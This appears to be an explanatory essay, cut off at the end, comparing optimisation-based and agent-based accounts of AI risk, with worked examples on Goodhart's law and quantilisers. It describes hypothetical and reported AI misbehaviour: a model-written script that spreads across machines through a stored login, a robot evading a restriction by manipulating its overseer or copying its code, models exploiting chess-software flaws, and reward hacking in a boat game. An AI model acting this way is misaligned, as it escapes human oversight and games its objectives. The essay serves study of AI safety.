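# Optimisation processes or agents: two ways of describing advanced AI and what each predicts

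## What optimisation and agency mean, and why the choice of description matters

Writers on AI risk describe advanced AI in two main ways. Some treat an AI system as an optimisation process, which reliably steers part of the world into a small set of outcomes that would rarely arise by chance. Others treat it as an agent, which chooses actions by their expected effect on goals it represents. A few think neither description fits the systems companies build. The choice of description affects what people expect AI to do and which precautions they think are worth taking.

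Four familiar systems show how optimisation and agency differ. A thermostat holds a room near 20 degrees. A tree turns soil, water and light into a trunk and leaves, and keeps growing if someone cuts off a branch. A market moves grain to the cities that will pay for it, though no trader has planned any city's food supply. A chess program looks many moves ahead and usually checkmates its opponent. All four produce results that would almost never happen by chance, so all four arguably optimise. Only the chess program obviously compares possible actions by their likely results. Whether any of the others is an agent depends on the definition of "agent", and the definitions in use differ more than the shared vocabulary suggests.

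### Optimisation power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, an early and influential essay by a writer on AI risk, began with a car. A Toyota Corolla contains something like 10²⁹ atoms, and almost none of the ways of arranging those atoms gives anything that drives. Whatever process produced the Corolla hit a very small target, and Yudkowsky proposed to measure how small. List the possible outcomes and rank them by the preferences of the process, which may be explicit or merely implied by what it does. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one the process reached, divide by the number of all possible outcomes, and take minus the base-2 logarithm:

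optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all possible outcomes)

The result is measured in bits. A process that reaches the best of 1,024 outcomes exerts 10 bits of optimisation, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such measures, reaching the second best of eight outcomes takes 2 bits, since two of the eight are at least that good. At 20 bits, only about one outcome in a million is at least as good as the one reached, and each further bit halves that fraction.

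Anyone who uses the formula has to supply a ranking of outcomes and a baseline, and either can be chosen badly. Any particular string of 30 coin flips has a chance of about one in a billion. If someone could declare afterwards that a hidden mind wanted exactly that string, the flips would count as 30 bits of optimisation. Yudkowsky ruled this out in a second essay, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), with a condition about prediction. Ascribing a goal to a system must shorten the total description of what happens, even after counting the length of the goal, and no better description may make the goal unnecessary. A coin that always lands heads fails the condition, because "it always lands heads" is already a complete account. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, passes, because an opponent can predict its victory much more easily than its moves.

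The baseline is harder to choose. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the plain count with a default probability, the chance of a result this good if the system had done nothing. One reader commented that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so the number of bits may depend more on the surroundings than on the system. The reader added that finding the correct default is the entire problem. Yudkowsky concedes that exact figures cannot be obtained outside small, formal domains. So when people call one AI system a stronger optimiser than another, they have seldom calculated the difference.

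Optimisation power in this sense also differs from intelligence, a term Yudkowsky reserves for optimisation that uses few resources and works across many domains. Evolution produced the butterfly, but it required an ecosystem of millions of species and vast stretches of time. Deep Blue had great optimisation power over chess positions and, according to the LessWrong wiki's entry *Optimization* (2024), almost none over anything else.

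Yudkowsky wrote "optimisation process" rather than "optimiser" because he wanted a term that covers natural selection, and also the making of a nuclear power plant, which takes an economy and a history of science as well as engineers. The term therefore also covers the market in the opening list. He also held that the idea of a powerful optimisation process is necessary and sufficient for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. If a machine's outputs kill everyone, they do so whether or not the machine is "really" intelligent.

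### Optimising systems

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines optimisation by the process that leads to a result, whereas Yudkowsky's measure applies to the finished result. Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess of x = 1.0 and scores each guess by (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is right. At each step, the program computes the slope of that score, 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of the slope from x. At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004. The guesses rise towards 1.41421356, and the program stops when the slope is almost zero.

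Suppose someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running. The slope there is 84, so the next guess is 2.916, and the program gradually returns to the same answer as before. Most software would crash or give a wrong result after such tampering.

Flint generalises from this to define an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, which he calls the basin of attraction, and that keeps moving towards them when something disturbs it. The system includes everything involved, the computer as well as the number. A building crew locked into a sealed site with food, materials and a blueprint forms an optimising system together with the site, because if someone knocks down a wall at night, the crew will rebuild it in the morning. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimising system,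 because if one of them is nudged, they all come to rest somewhere else.

Every basin has limits, and the square-root program's is smaller than Flint says. He counts every number the computer can store as a starting state, but if the guess is overwritten with −1, his code ends at minus the square root of two. His definition allows for such limits, and it needs no preference ranking and no estimate of what would have happened by chance.

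He then compares optimising systems along three dimensions, using the examples of a ball rolling in a valley, the same ball with a robot whose job is to get it to the bottom, and a tree.

*Robustness* is the range and size of the disturbances that a system can absorb. The ball alone recovers from a push but not from a barrier across the slope. A good robot can lift the ball over the barrier, but it also adds weak points, since one cut wire or one wrong bit in its memory may leave it useless. The tree is remarkably robust. It keeps growing if someone moves its soil or strips its leaves, and it grows a new trunk if someone saws through the old one at the base.

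*Duality* is the degree to which an observer can separate the part that does the optimising from the part that undergoes it. This is easy with the robot, because the robot moves the ball. The tree cannot be divided this way. Natural selection may explain how the seed came to exist, but it is not something in the plot of ground that makes this tree grow. DNA is a better candidate for the optimising part, but it does nothing without the cell around it, and the tree carries copies in all its cells.

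*Retargetability* is how easily a small change can give the system a different target while leaving it as capable as before. Flipping one sign in the robot's code would make it carry the ball to the highest point of the valley, overcoming obstacles just as well. No microscopic change gives the ball on its own a different target. The tree lies in between, because giving it leaves of another shape would require editing the genes in all of its cells at once. Flint suspects that retargetability is close to what people mean by an agent. It also shows why a small mistake in an AI system's goal could matter so much, since the mistake may redirect the system's efforts without weakening them.

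Flint treats goal-directed agents as a subset of optimising systems, and optimising systems as a subset of AI systems. A network that labels faces in photographs is an AI system but not an optimising one, because it does not move anything towards a target. A robot that takes a ball to a chosen spot is an agent. A tree is his example of an optimising system that is not an agent.

A reviewer of the essay objected that trees are not AI, and asked for an example of an optimising AI system that is not an agent. The reviewer sees agency as optimisation plus learning, meaning that an agent can steer any of a whole class of worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without learning, "optimisation risk" also includes pandemics and runaway global warming, which call for quite different remedies. This complaint about scope is fair, but the missing example seems a less serious problem. Flint's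 square-root program works by gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks, and most people would hesitate to call either the program or the procedure an agent.

### The bottle cap and the liver

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, had two counterexamples to definitions like Yudkowsky's, and Flint wrote partly in answer to them. The first is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle. Of all the ways the water molecules could be spread inside and outside the bottle, only a tiny share have every molecule inside, so the cap seems to score an enormous number of bits without taking any action. The second is the liver. People whose livers fail stop earning money, so a working liver helps its owner's bank balance a great deal, but it would be absurd to call the liver an optimiser of bank balances.

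Yudkowsky's condition about better descriptions rules out the bottle cap, since "a rigid lid" is all anyone needs to know about it. The liver is harder to rule out this way because livers are complicated.

Flint responds to the bottle cap example by saying that the target states and the starting states are the same. The water begins inside and stays inside, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return. He rejects the question about the liver. He argues that a person working for money, taken together with the surrounding economy, is an optimising system, and he thinks asking which organ does the optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

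Flint's definition handles the bottle cap well, but its answer about the liver has a drawback. The definition applies only to the system as a whole, so an engineer can't use it to find out whether a trained network contains something that optimises for the wrong result. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) similarly objects that the definition doesn't specify which part of an optimising system is the agent and which part is its environment.

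A rival definition depends on how a system works internally. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, quoted by Abram Demski (2019) in *Selection vs Control*, calls a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective that the system explicitly represents. This rightly excludes the bottle cap, but it also excludes the tree and perhaps a guided missile that steers by fixed formulas.

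Demski thinks the word "optimisation" covers two different things. In *selection*, a process can try many options, score each, and keep the best. In *control*, a process has only one attempt and must adjust its actions as it goes, like a heat-seeking missile. A chess program does both, because it must play a single game well and chooses each move by searching through thousands of possible continuations. Demski grants that a controller that searches internally is clearly agent-like, but suspects that systems become agent-like somewhat before that stage.

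### Agents and expected utility

Describing a system as an agent shifts attention from the outcomes it reaches to how it chooses its actions. An agent represents a goal in some way, judges what its actions would lead to, and chooses actions on that basis. The weaker term "goal-directed" applies to anything whose behaviour brings about a particular outcome even when circumstances change.

Many writers use "agent" for the weaker idea. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines agency as observable goal-directed behaviour, so a chess program is an agent because it moves reliably towards checkmate against any opponent. This definition leaves little difference between agents and Flint's optimising systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "AI agents" for systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight, which describes a kind of product without specifying how it works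 inside. Researchers have also proposed tests for agency, such as whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

Economists and decision theorists have an idealised version, the expected utility maximiser. It assigns a number, called utility, to every possible outcome. For each available action, it multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability given that action, then adds up the products. It takes the action with the highest total.

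A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave an example of why ranking outcomes isn't always enough to choose between actions. Five outcomes are ranked from A (worst) to E (best). One action gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and another gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The ranking alone can't settle which action is better. If the utilities from A to E are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both actions have an expected utility of 2.4. If the utility of E is 5 instead, the second action is better, with an expected utility of 3.0. The commenter took this to be the main difference between optimisation and agency, because gradient descent and natural selection need only a ranking, while a system that chooses between uncertain prospects needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. Another participant answered that a system could manage without utilities, for instance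 by averaging the two options and sampling from the result.

The standard argument for treating rational choice as utility maximisation is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, states it in terms of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. The theorem has four conditions:

- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
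- *Transitivity*: its preferences never run in a circle.
- *Continuity*: a small change in the probabilities does not abruptly reverse a preference.
- *Independence*: mixing both lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, changes nothing.

An agent that meets all four behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, which is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

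"As if" means that the agent need not contain a utility function. The theorem also does not show that real systems meet its conditions, but Levine gives a reason why they might come to do so. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original fruit and less money, so competition may over time favour systems without circular preferences. However, exact maximisation takes far more computation than any real system has, so the expected utility maximiser is a limiting case that is useful for proving things.

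The four systems from the beginning now sort as follows.

| System | Moves to a small target despite disturbance | Searches among options | Chooses by expected effect on a represented goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with heater and room | Yes | No | No: it has a set temperature but does not weigh actions |
| Tree in its soil | Yes | No | No |
| Market | Often, as prices adjust after a shock | The traders do | The traders do; for the market as a whole this is in dispute |
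| Chess program | Yes, on the board | Yes | Yes, on the board |

Levine prefers to treat agency as a matter of degree. A thermostat pursues a temperature, a chess engine plans its way to checkmate, and a human chooses goals, revises them and may follow them for decades. Levine says no one has yet defined exactly what increases along this scale.

### How developers train a language model and run it as an agent

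Current AI systems are harder to classify than a chess program because of how developers make them. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, the network processes a huge body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that token's probability. This is the same arithmetic as in the square-root program, but with billions of numbers instead of one. This stage produces a base model, which can continue any text plausibly.

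Developers then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, and some also shape its personality. In recent years they have added reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem, an automatic check scores the attempt, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. Levine warns that a model trained this way often does not end up wanting high scores, especially when it meets situations unlike those in training. He adds that a theory that predicted a model's motives from its training would be an important advance.

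To run the model as an agent, a developer wraps it in a loop. Ordinary software gives the model a goal in plain language and a set of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes what to do next, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) uses much the same parts in its working definition of an AI agent, which requires a goal, a memory, and something that generates a course of action while the system is running. This excludes a robot that follows a preset path. Such systems can now do long stretches of work. On one set of software tasks, AI in 2019 succeeded about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person seconds. By May 2026, it succeeded at the same rate on tasks that would take a skilled person about sixteen hours.

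The training procedure optimises, since it drives a score in one direction, but that does not mean the finished network optimises anything. Someone designed the bottle cap to keep water in, yet the cap does not search for anything. The running system has a goal in the sense that someone typed one in. The rival descriptions disagree about whether the system also has goals of its own, which would outlast the task or conflict with it.

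### Two predictions that separate the descriptions

If the danger comes from optimisation, it can exist even when no system intends anything. Levine describes one way this might happen, in which competition pushes firms to hand decisions to technology they do not understand, and firms that hold back lose out to those that do so. Searching a model for a hidden plan would then be of limited help, because there may not be one. If the danger comes from agency, the central question is what a system is trying to do, and one obvious precaution is to build systems without long-term goals.

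Both accounts allow for recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement raises the ability to make further ones, but they differ on what would drive it. On the agency account, a capable system has its own reason to improve itself, because a more capable version would serve its goals better, and it might do so without anyone asking. On the optimisation account, no system needs such a reason. Companies use AI to build better AI because their rivals do, and they keep the cycle going through their budgets and product launches. Someone who thinks that neither description fits would expect AI to speed up research only for as long as people direct it to.

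The two accounts also differ on *resource acquisition*. The agency account relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals favour the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources. On this account, an AI system might gather money, computing power or access that its task does not require. The optimisation account also predicts accumulation, but through growth and selection, because firms and technologies that reinvest their returns in expansion come to hold most of the resources, whatever anyone inside them intends. The amount of computing power in use may rise at the same rate in both cases, so we cannot tell which account is right by measuring that growth. Better evidence would be a record of how a particular acquisition happened, and whether it went ahead after the people in charge had told the system to stop.

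## The view that strong optimisation is dangerous with or without an agent

If optimisation is dangerous by itself, someone should be able to describe a system that has no goals of its own and still leads to disaster. Veedrac (2022), in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, tries to do this with a story about a language model. Veedrac is the author's username on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate takes place. Partway through the essay, Veedrac asks readers to say which of the model's apparent safeguards will fail, because Veedrac thinks people on both sides of the question seldom commit to specifics.

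### A language model and a request for paperclips

The model in the story predicts text. It has better intuition than any human who has ever lived, but it has no wants or memory and cannot plan more than about ten seconds ahead. A user asks it for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it recommends buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it answers with a shell script, a few lines of instructions that a computer can run directly.

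The script first prompts the model with a description of the task and a request for a list of ideas. For each idea, it prompts the model for code that implements it, then runs that code immediately without showing it to anyone.

Veedrac argues that to produce this answer, the model only needs to have learned that models like itself can write small programs, and that running several programs is a reasonable way to try several ideas. It needs no hidden motive. The model lacks the information needed to call itself, so the command it uses is a plausible guess. The script as printed also misspells a variable, so it would keep requesting code to implement a blank suggestion.

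In the story, the user reads the script and decides not to run it. Veedrac considers what might have happened if the user had run it. The code might have crashed, or it might have placed some unwanted orders and sent a lot of email. In the third possibility, one copy of the model outputs a suggestion that all the programs be given the time remaining. Another copy has to rewrite the parent script to do this, and the new version also prompts the model for ways to improve the script. The programs spread to other machines using a login command left in the computer's history. One branch starts saving its results in a database, becomes better coordinated than the others, and shuts them down. By then the system is pursuing paperclips very effectively, although the model inside it is no smarter than at the start.

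This third outcome assumes much more than the script does. The commenter DPiepgrass asked why a model with no conception of itself would start working out its role in a larger agent. Veedrac answered that the prompts would describe that role. If a prompt describes a tree of model calls with the goal of getting paperclips, a good continuation has to take that description into account, whether or not the model believes it. Another commenter, Nick Lacombe, said the model must still be clever enough to combine its copies' outputs into something coherent, and Veedrac agreed. So the loop can add a great deal, but probably only if the model is already strong.

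Several of the story's assumptions have aged badly, as this comparison shows.

| Deficiency of the 2022 model | Why it seemed to make the model safe | Models that developers run as agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No wants | Nothing pushes it to gather resources | Developers also train models to succeed at tasks; whether this gives them wants is in dispute |
| About ten seconds of thought and no memory | It can't follow a long plan | Models reason in writing for long stretches, and the surrounding software stores earlier steps |
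| No knowledge that others lack | People can check its ideas | Agents run experiments and keep notes, so findings can build up during a task |
| No idea of itself as a real machine | It has no reason to prefer acting on the real world | Developers tell models what they are and which tools they control |
| No knowledge of local details | Its plans would fail in practice | Agents search the web and read files |
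| A patchwork of tricks, with no general method of reasoning | It can't improve its own thinking indefinitely | Still uncertain, though agents now finish tasks that take skilled people many hours |
| A person reads the script first | The user can refuse to run it | Agents often run code before anyone has read it |

The limit on planning was doubtful even in 2022. One commenter, janus, pointed out that a language model can carry information forward by writing it down, since it reads its earlier text before producing more. Another, Kronopath, later linked to a tool that let people operate a computer's command line by typing plain English to GPT-3, an early language model, and predicted that someone would always run the code. According to *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, AI development and deployment increasingly rely on systems' capacity to act on the world and on other agents.

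These changes make the story more realistic in one way, because developers now supply the loop and a model no longer has to invent it. But they also make the story weaker evidence that agency is unnecessary, since the systems that worry people today are mostly agents by design. Most of these loops finish their task or fail at it without growing into anything larger, so a loop alone is not enough to create the danger. This fits Veedrac's view that the danger depends on how capable the model is.

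### Where Veedrac locates the danger

Veedrac concludes that an agent carries out the harm, but that very good answers to general questions make that harm possible. In the comments, Veedrac describes agency as mainly a way to use power, not a source of it. Dogs are agents, but people don't consider them a threat to civilisation, whereas a nuclear weapon is extremely well optimised for its purpose without being an agent.

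The essay supports this with a series of attempted fixes. The user forbids the model to call itself, so it recommends calling a different model. The user asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, and the model helps invent self-replicating nanotechnology, which would kill everyone if someone sent it the wrong instructions. The user then restricts the model to improving ordinary technology. It makes computers much better, and somebody else uses them to build a dangerous AI. The model doesn't act on its own initiative in any of these cases. Each restriction rules out one way of producing a good answer, and the next best answer is dangerous for a different reason.

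Eli Tyre praised the essay but questioned whether extreme optimisation always has dangerous results. He gave the example of measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom. The equipment might be dangerous, but the result is just a number on paper. Veedrac replied that the measurement is safe because a number can vary in so few ways. The same is true of a procedure that finds the root of an equation. But a baseball optimised for speed without limit would be dangerous, because at extreme speeds it would also produce radiation.

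Tyre argued that extremes tend to be harmful because human life depends on many conditions staying within narrow ranges, including the oxygen in the air, the sunlight reaching the ground and the virulence of viruses. Pushing any one quantity far beyond its usual range will probably move some of the others. He added that if the world still looks normal, nobody has optimised anything very hard. The argument is plausible for an optimiser that can alter anything and ignores costs. It is less convincing for a request such as "the cheapest way to get 10,000 paperclips by Friday", where the best answer may well be to buy them from a shop.

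Veedrac also concedes that it matters whether the model is an agent. The user in the story found it easy to leave the script alone, but refusing might have been much harder if an intelligent agent had been trying to get the script run.

### Goodhart's law in numbers

The essay relies on intuition to connect very good answers with bad results. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes a more exact mechanism. The harder people optimise a measure that stands in for their goal, the worse it becomes as a guide to that goal.

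Suppose a company is choosing among 1,000 designs. Each design has a true value, which the company can't see, and a score, which equals the true value plus an error. The true value and the error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score therefore has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winning design will therefore score about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Because true value and error vary equally, each accounts for half of a high score on average:

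expected true value = score × 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 4.6 ÷ 2 = 2.3

The company gets a good design, but its expected true value is only half its score. If the company could have measured true value directly, it could have found a design worth about 3.2. With a million designs, the highest-scoring one scores about 6.9 and has an expected true value of about 3.4. By Yudkowsky's measure, the first ten bits of selection add 2.3 units of true value and the next ten add 1.1. Searching harder therefore still improves the expected result, even though the gap between score and true value keeps growing.

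The result is very different if the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than on a bell curve. Suppose the error is always at least 1, and the chance that it exceeds any larger number x is 1/x. An error above 5 then occurs one time in five, compared with about one time in 3.5 million for the bell curve. Among 1,000 designs, about ten have errors above 100, and on average one has an error above 1,000. The true values still lie between about −3 and 3. The design with the highest score is therefore almost always the one with the biggest error, and its true value is close to a random draw. Its expected true value is about 0.002 with 1,000 designs and about 0.000002 with a million, so searching more makes the result slightly worse.

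Optimisation can go wrong when its objective has a loophole. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an AI system trained to earn points learned to circle endlessly through the same checkpoints without finishing the race. Circling earned more points than racing normally could, so a stronger search was more likely to find the loop.

Independent errors can make a search no better than picking a design at random, but on average they can't make it worse. For optimisation to do harm, true value must fall as the error rises. This happens if a design gets a high score by damaging something the score leaves out, as when a factory cuts costs by dumping waste in a river. The argument for disaster therefore requires a measure whose highest scores come at the expense of things people care about, not just an imperfect measure.

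### Why training leaves a gap

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that general-purpose AI is likely to have this problem. They begin with what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the common belief that a trained model actually satisfies the objective its developers set. They divide a model's shortfall from the ideal into three parts:

total shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

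Approximation error arises because a network of limited size can't represent the ideal solution exactly. Estimation error arises because developers have only a sample of the situations in which a model will be used. A program that learned to recognise insects mostly from photographs taken among leaves may fail when an insect is on something else. Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best possible weights. None of these errors can be negative, so the assumption holds only if all three are zero, and in practice none of them is.

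Even a model with no shortfall would optimise the wrong thing to some extent, because developers can't write down everything they want. Companies often train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its predictions as a score. That second model has its own three kinds of error.

According to mathematical work that Maier and colleagues draw on, the effect of strong optimisation depends mainly on whether the error or the true goal has the heavier tail. If the goal does, further optimisation keeps improving the result. A search for new drugs might be like this, if a few compounds are vastly better than all the others and the tests are reasonably good. As the error's tail grows heavier, the link between score and goal weakens until further optimisation is useless. If the tail is heavier still, further optimisation lowers the expected value of the goal, in some cases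 without limit.

They consider this last situation a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since human preferences have many dimensions and the error can grow along any dimension the score ignores. They cite a case in which advanced models, told to beat a strong chess program, often exploited flaws in the software around the game after predicting that they would lose by legal play.

The first half of Maier and colleagues' argument is much more secure than the second, because every trained model has some gap between intention and behaviour. The mathematical results hold only for particular families of distributions, and Maier and colleagues say that nobody can measure the relevant tails, because nobody can write down the true goal. There are therefore no grounds for confidence either that optimisation is safe or that it becomes harmful. The final step to loss of control also relies on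 agency, since it assumes that instrumental convergence will lead increasingly agentic systems to protect themselves and gather resources.

### Optimisation without limit

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine the most extreme version of the claim, that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They call this the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, where "weak" means that extinction follows only in the limit of extreme optimisation. They take no position on whether the claim is true, but they set out a representative argument for it with four premises.

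1. *People can't specify their values perfectly.* Concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics. An AI told to maximise the number of smiling humans might find that microscopic pictures of smiling humans count, and fill the solar system with them.
2. *A slightly wrong goal creates incentives to disrupt the environment.* Almost anything can be taken apart for resources, and more resources allow more pictures.
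3. *Extreme disruption would kill everyone.* Humans depend on their bodies and surroundings to survive. They would also object long before the end, which could make it useful to remove them first.
4. *Restrictions fail against a sufficiently powerful agent.* The agent could act through people or institutions, build helpers or copies of itself, tamper with the restriction, or do something its designers had not foreseen.

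To illustrate the last premise, they imagine a powerful robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could promise someone a reward for acting on its behalf, upload its code to a nearby computer, or rub out the chalk. It might even find a way to manipulate its overseer into withdrawing the order.

The first premise is the hardest to dispute. The second draws on instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that none of the leading defences of that claim establishes it in a form strong enough to show that AI systems would disempower humanity. The third premise seems reasonable if the disruption really is unlimited. The fourth depends heavily on the words "sufficiently powerful", because a restriction that fails against an imaginary agent of unlimited ability may work well against an actual one.

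The argument also supports Veedrac less than it first appears to. Kovarik and colleagues limit their paper to agentic AI with misaligned goals, and their fourth premise explicitly refers to an agent. Some of their reasoning would also apply to a search process with no goals of its own. If a program ranks every possible plan by the number of paperclips it yields, the top plans will use up the Earth's resources. But someone must then carry out the plan, because a program that only ranks plans has no goal that would lead it to act on them.

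The claim may be hard to test. Kovarik and colleagues list five conditions that a mathematical model or simulation would have to meet to be very informative. For example, an environment in which the AI chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm" leaves out the difficulty of saying what harm is. Many existing test environments have no outcome that could represent extinction. Each condition makes a model more complicated, so one that meets them all may be too complex to analyse rigorously. Experiments with real systems might require building the very AI that is feared. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that current scientific methods may be unable to detect the risk, if it exists. This is a reason for caution about the claim as well as about AI, because errors in a prediction are hard to correct when nobody can safely test it.

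### Two objections

The commenter mesaoptimizer summarised Veedrac's essay as saying that agency is "orthogonal" to optimisation power, meaning that either can vary without the other. Veedrac accepted this as a reasonable summary. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, called the claim clearly false for any reasonable definitions of the two terms. He objected to the idea that a system could make a complete plan and need agency only to execute it, because in practice you have to keep thinking while you carry out a plan.

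Veedrac answered that the story doesn't separate planning from execution in this way. The model produces one step at a time, and its optimisation power is its ability to suggest a good next step given what has already happened, which is separate from taking that step. Ngo said he had not read the essay very carefully and might have misunderstood it, but that his concerns still applied to this reply.

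Ngo seems right that optimisation power and agency are not independent. Yudkowsky measures optimisation power by the outcome a process reaches, so an excellent plan that nobody carries out has very little. Giving the same model tools and letting it react to results increases its optimisation power. Optimisation and agency overlap even more on long tasks, where a good next step has to fit with earlier steps and with what the system will do later. Veedrac's narrower point still holds, though. If two agents are equally determined to get paperclips, the one that can find better answers is more dangerous, and determination does not explain the difference.

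The second objection is that pure optimisers, which push a single measure as far as it will go, may be rare or may not exist. SJ Beard has raised a related doubt about agents. In the discussion of the 2026 post *Agency is not a natural kind*, Beard describes the usual idea of agency as goal-directedness plus something like strategic planning or a drive towards coherence. Beard argues that using the term more specifically would discourage people from reading purposes into AI systems. The word "optimiser" can similarly mislead people into thinking that a system which improves some score would keep improving it forever.

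Current training methods give this objection some support. Maier and colleagues note that developers train models in several stages with partly conflicting objectives, and often add penalties for moving too far from the previous stage. The resulting model isn't a pure optimiser of any of those objectives. This matters a lot for the extinction argument, which applies only in the limit, but less for Veedrac's argument, in which the model doesn't maximise anything and is dangerous merely because it is very good at answering questions. The disagreement is about how much optimisation it takes to cause a disaster. Kovarik and colleagues mention that a stronger version of their law would estimate this amount, but they don't attempt one.

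### Limiting how hard a system optimises

If the danger comes from optimising too hard, an obvious precaution is to optimise less. Maier and colleagues call for a principled limit on optimisation, which developers could impose by stopping training early or restricting the model's size. Early stopping is already common, and they list it among the reasons models fall short of their objectives. They would accept a larger shortfall to avoid the worse error of optimising too hard.

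Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can find in advance the point where optimisation turns harmful, which makes it hard to know when to stop. In the heavy-tailed example above, the score keeps rising while the true value drops back towards zero, so a developer who looked only at the score would see steady progress. Checking some results by hand would help only if people can recognise a good result.

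A *quantiliser* limits optimisation when it chooses an action. It starts with a baseline, such as the range of actions that people would ordinarily take, and ranks them by score. A maximiser would take the top action, but a quantiliser picks at random from a top fraction, such as the best 1%. If an ordinary choice has a one-in-a-million chance of being catastrophic, picking from the best 1% can raise that chance by a factor of 100 at most, to one in 10,000. This limit holds even if the score is badly wrong, because the top 1% is the same size however the actions are ranked.

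For the 1,000 designs with bell-curve errors, a quantiliser gives up some expected value. Taking the highest-scoring design gives an expected true value of 2.3, while picking at random from the top 1% gives about 1.9, and from the top 10% about 1.2. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the quantiliser does better, with about 0.1 for the top 10% compared with 0.002 for the highest-scoring design. Both values are poor, so a quantiliser can't make up for a bad measure, and its main benefit is that it limits harm.

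That limit also weakens with use. After 10,000 independent choices, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, the overall chance is about 63%. A baseline of ordinary human actions contains few brilliant ones, so a quantiliser may help little with problems people have never solved. A limit inside the model also does not prevent optimisation outside it. A user who asks a restricted model for 1,000 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one adds about ten bits of selection. A company that adopts such limits on its own gives up performance that its customers can buy from a rival.

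## The view that markets and institutions are the optimisers to worry about

Some writers see that kind of rivalry as the main source of danger. They ask what markets, companies and governments, which already steer much of what happens in the world, would do if they no longer needed people. An AI system with goals of its own might make the outcome worse, but their argument does not depend on one.

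### Powerful systems that need no people

In *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* (2021), Flint tries to make the case from as few assumptions as possible. He leaves out agency and goals, and takes no view on whether AI will advance quickly or slowly. He calls a system powerful if a small change to it can have a much larger effect on the future of life on the planet. Courts, banks and governments are powerful in this sense, and all of them have needed humans as parts. If a court's staff all vanished, nobody would serve the summons in a new lawsuit. Google's search engine answers each query without human help, but would stop working if nobody maintained its software, data centres and power supply. A Mars rover can do a few things unaided, but affects the future only through the people who study its data.

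AI may produce the first powerful systems without human parts. Flint thinks this matters because people have improved aeroplanes, cookware and phones by tinkering with them, but can't tinker with human minds in the same way. A court can buy faster computers, for example, but it can't make its judges think faster. Engineers can improve every part of a system that has no people in it, so Flint expects such systems to become much more powerful over years or decades.

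Flint says that humans will gain power quickly for a period, whatever happens later, and that over the past ten thousand years growing human power has brought growing existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or permanent ruin. He doesn't argue that people will lose control of these systems. He compares humanity to a teenager who suddenly gains vast wealth and the ability to remake the physical world. The argument from history is the weakest part of the case because it relies on a single trend, and he grants that some rapid gains in power have made people safer.

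In 2021, Flint saw no difference between how fast companies were deploying machine learning and how fast ordinary economic incentives would lead them to deploy it. He takes this as evidence that nobody is coordinating the pace of AI. If countries had acquired nuclear weapons at the rate set by supply and demand, that rate might by luck have been the wisest one, but nobody would assume so.

An appendix contrasts agents with institutions. Developers might build goal-directed systems, which people would deal with as intelligent beings. Or they might gradually automate factories, government offices, financial systems and eventually courts. AI would then be less like a second species and more like the environment people live in. Flint's argument covers both possibilities, as well as a third in which the new systems are computer emulations of human minds. He thinks that understanding agency is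 central to solving the problem, but that the problem exists even without agency. Because he assumes so little, he can't say how an automated economy would go wrong, and he refers readers to Andrew Critch for that.

### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Critch, contains several stories in which humanity dies out and no single person, company or machine is the cause. The main story goes as follows.

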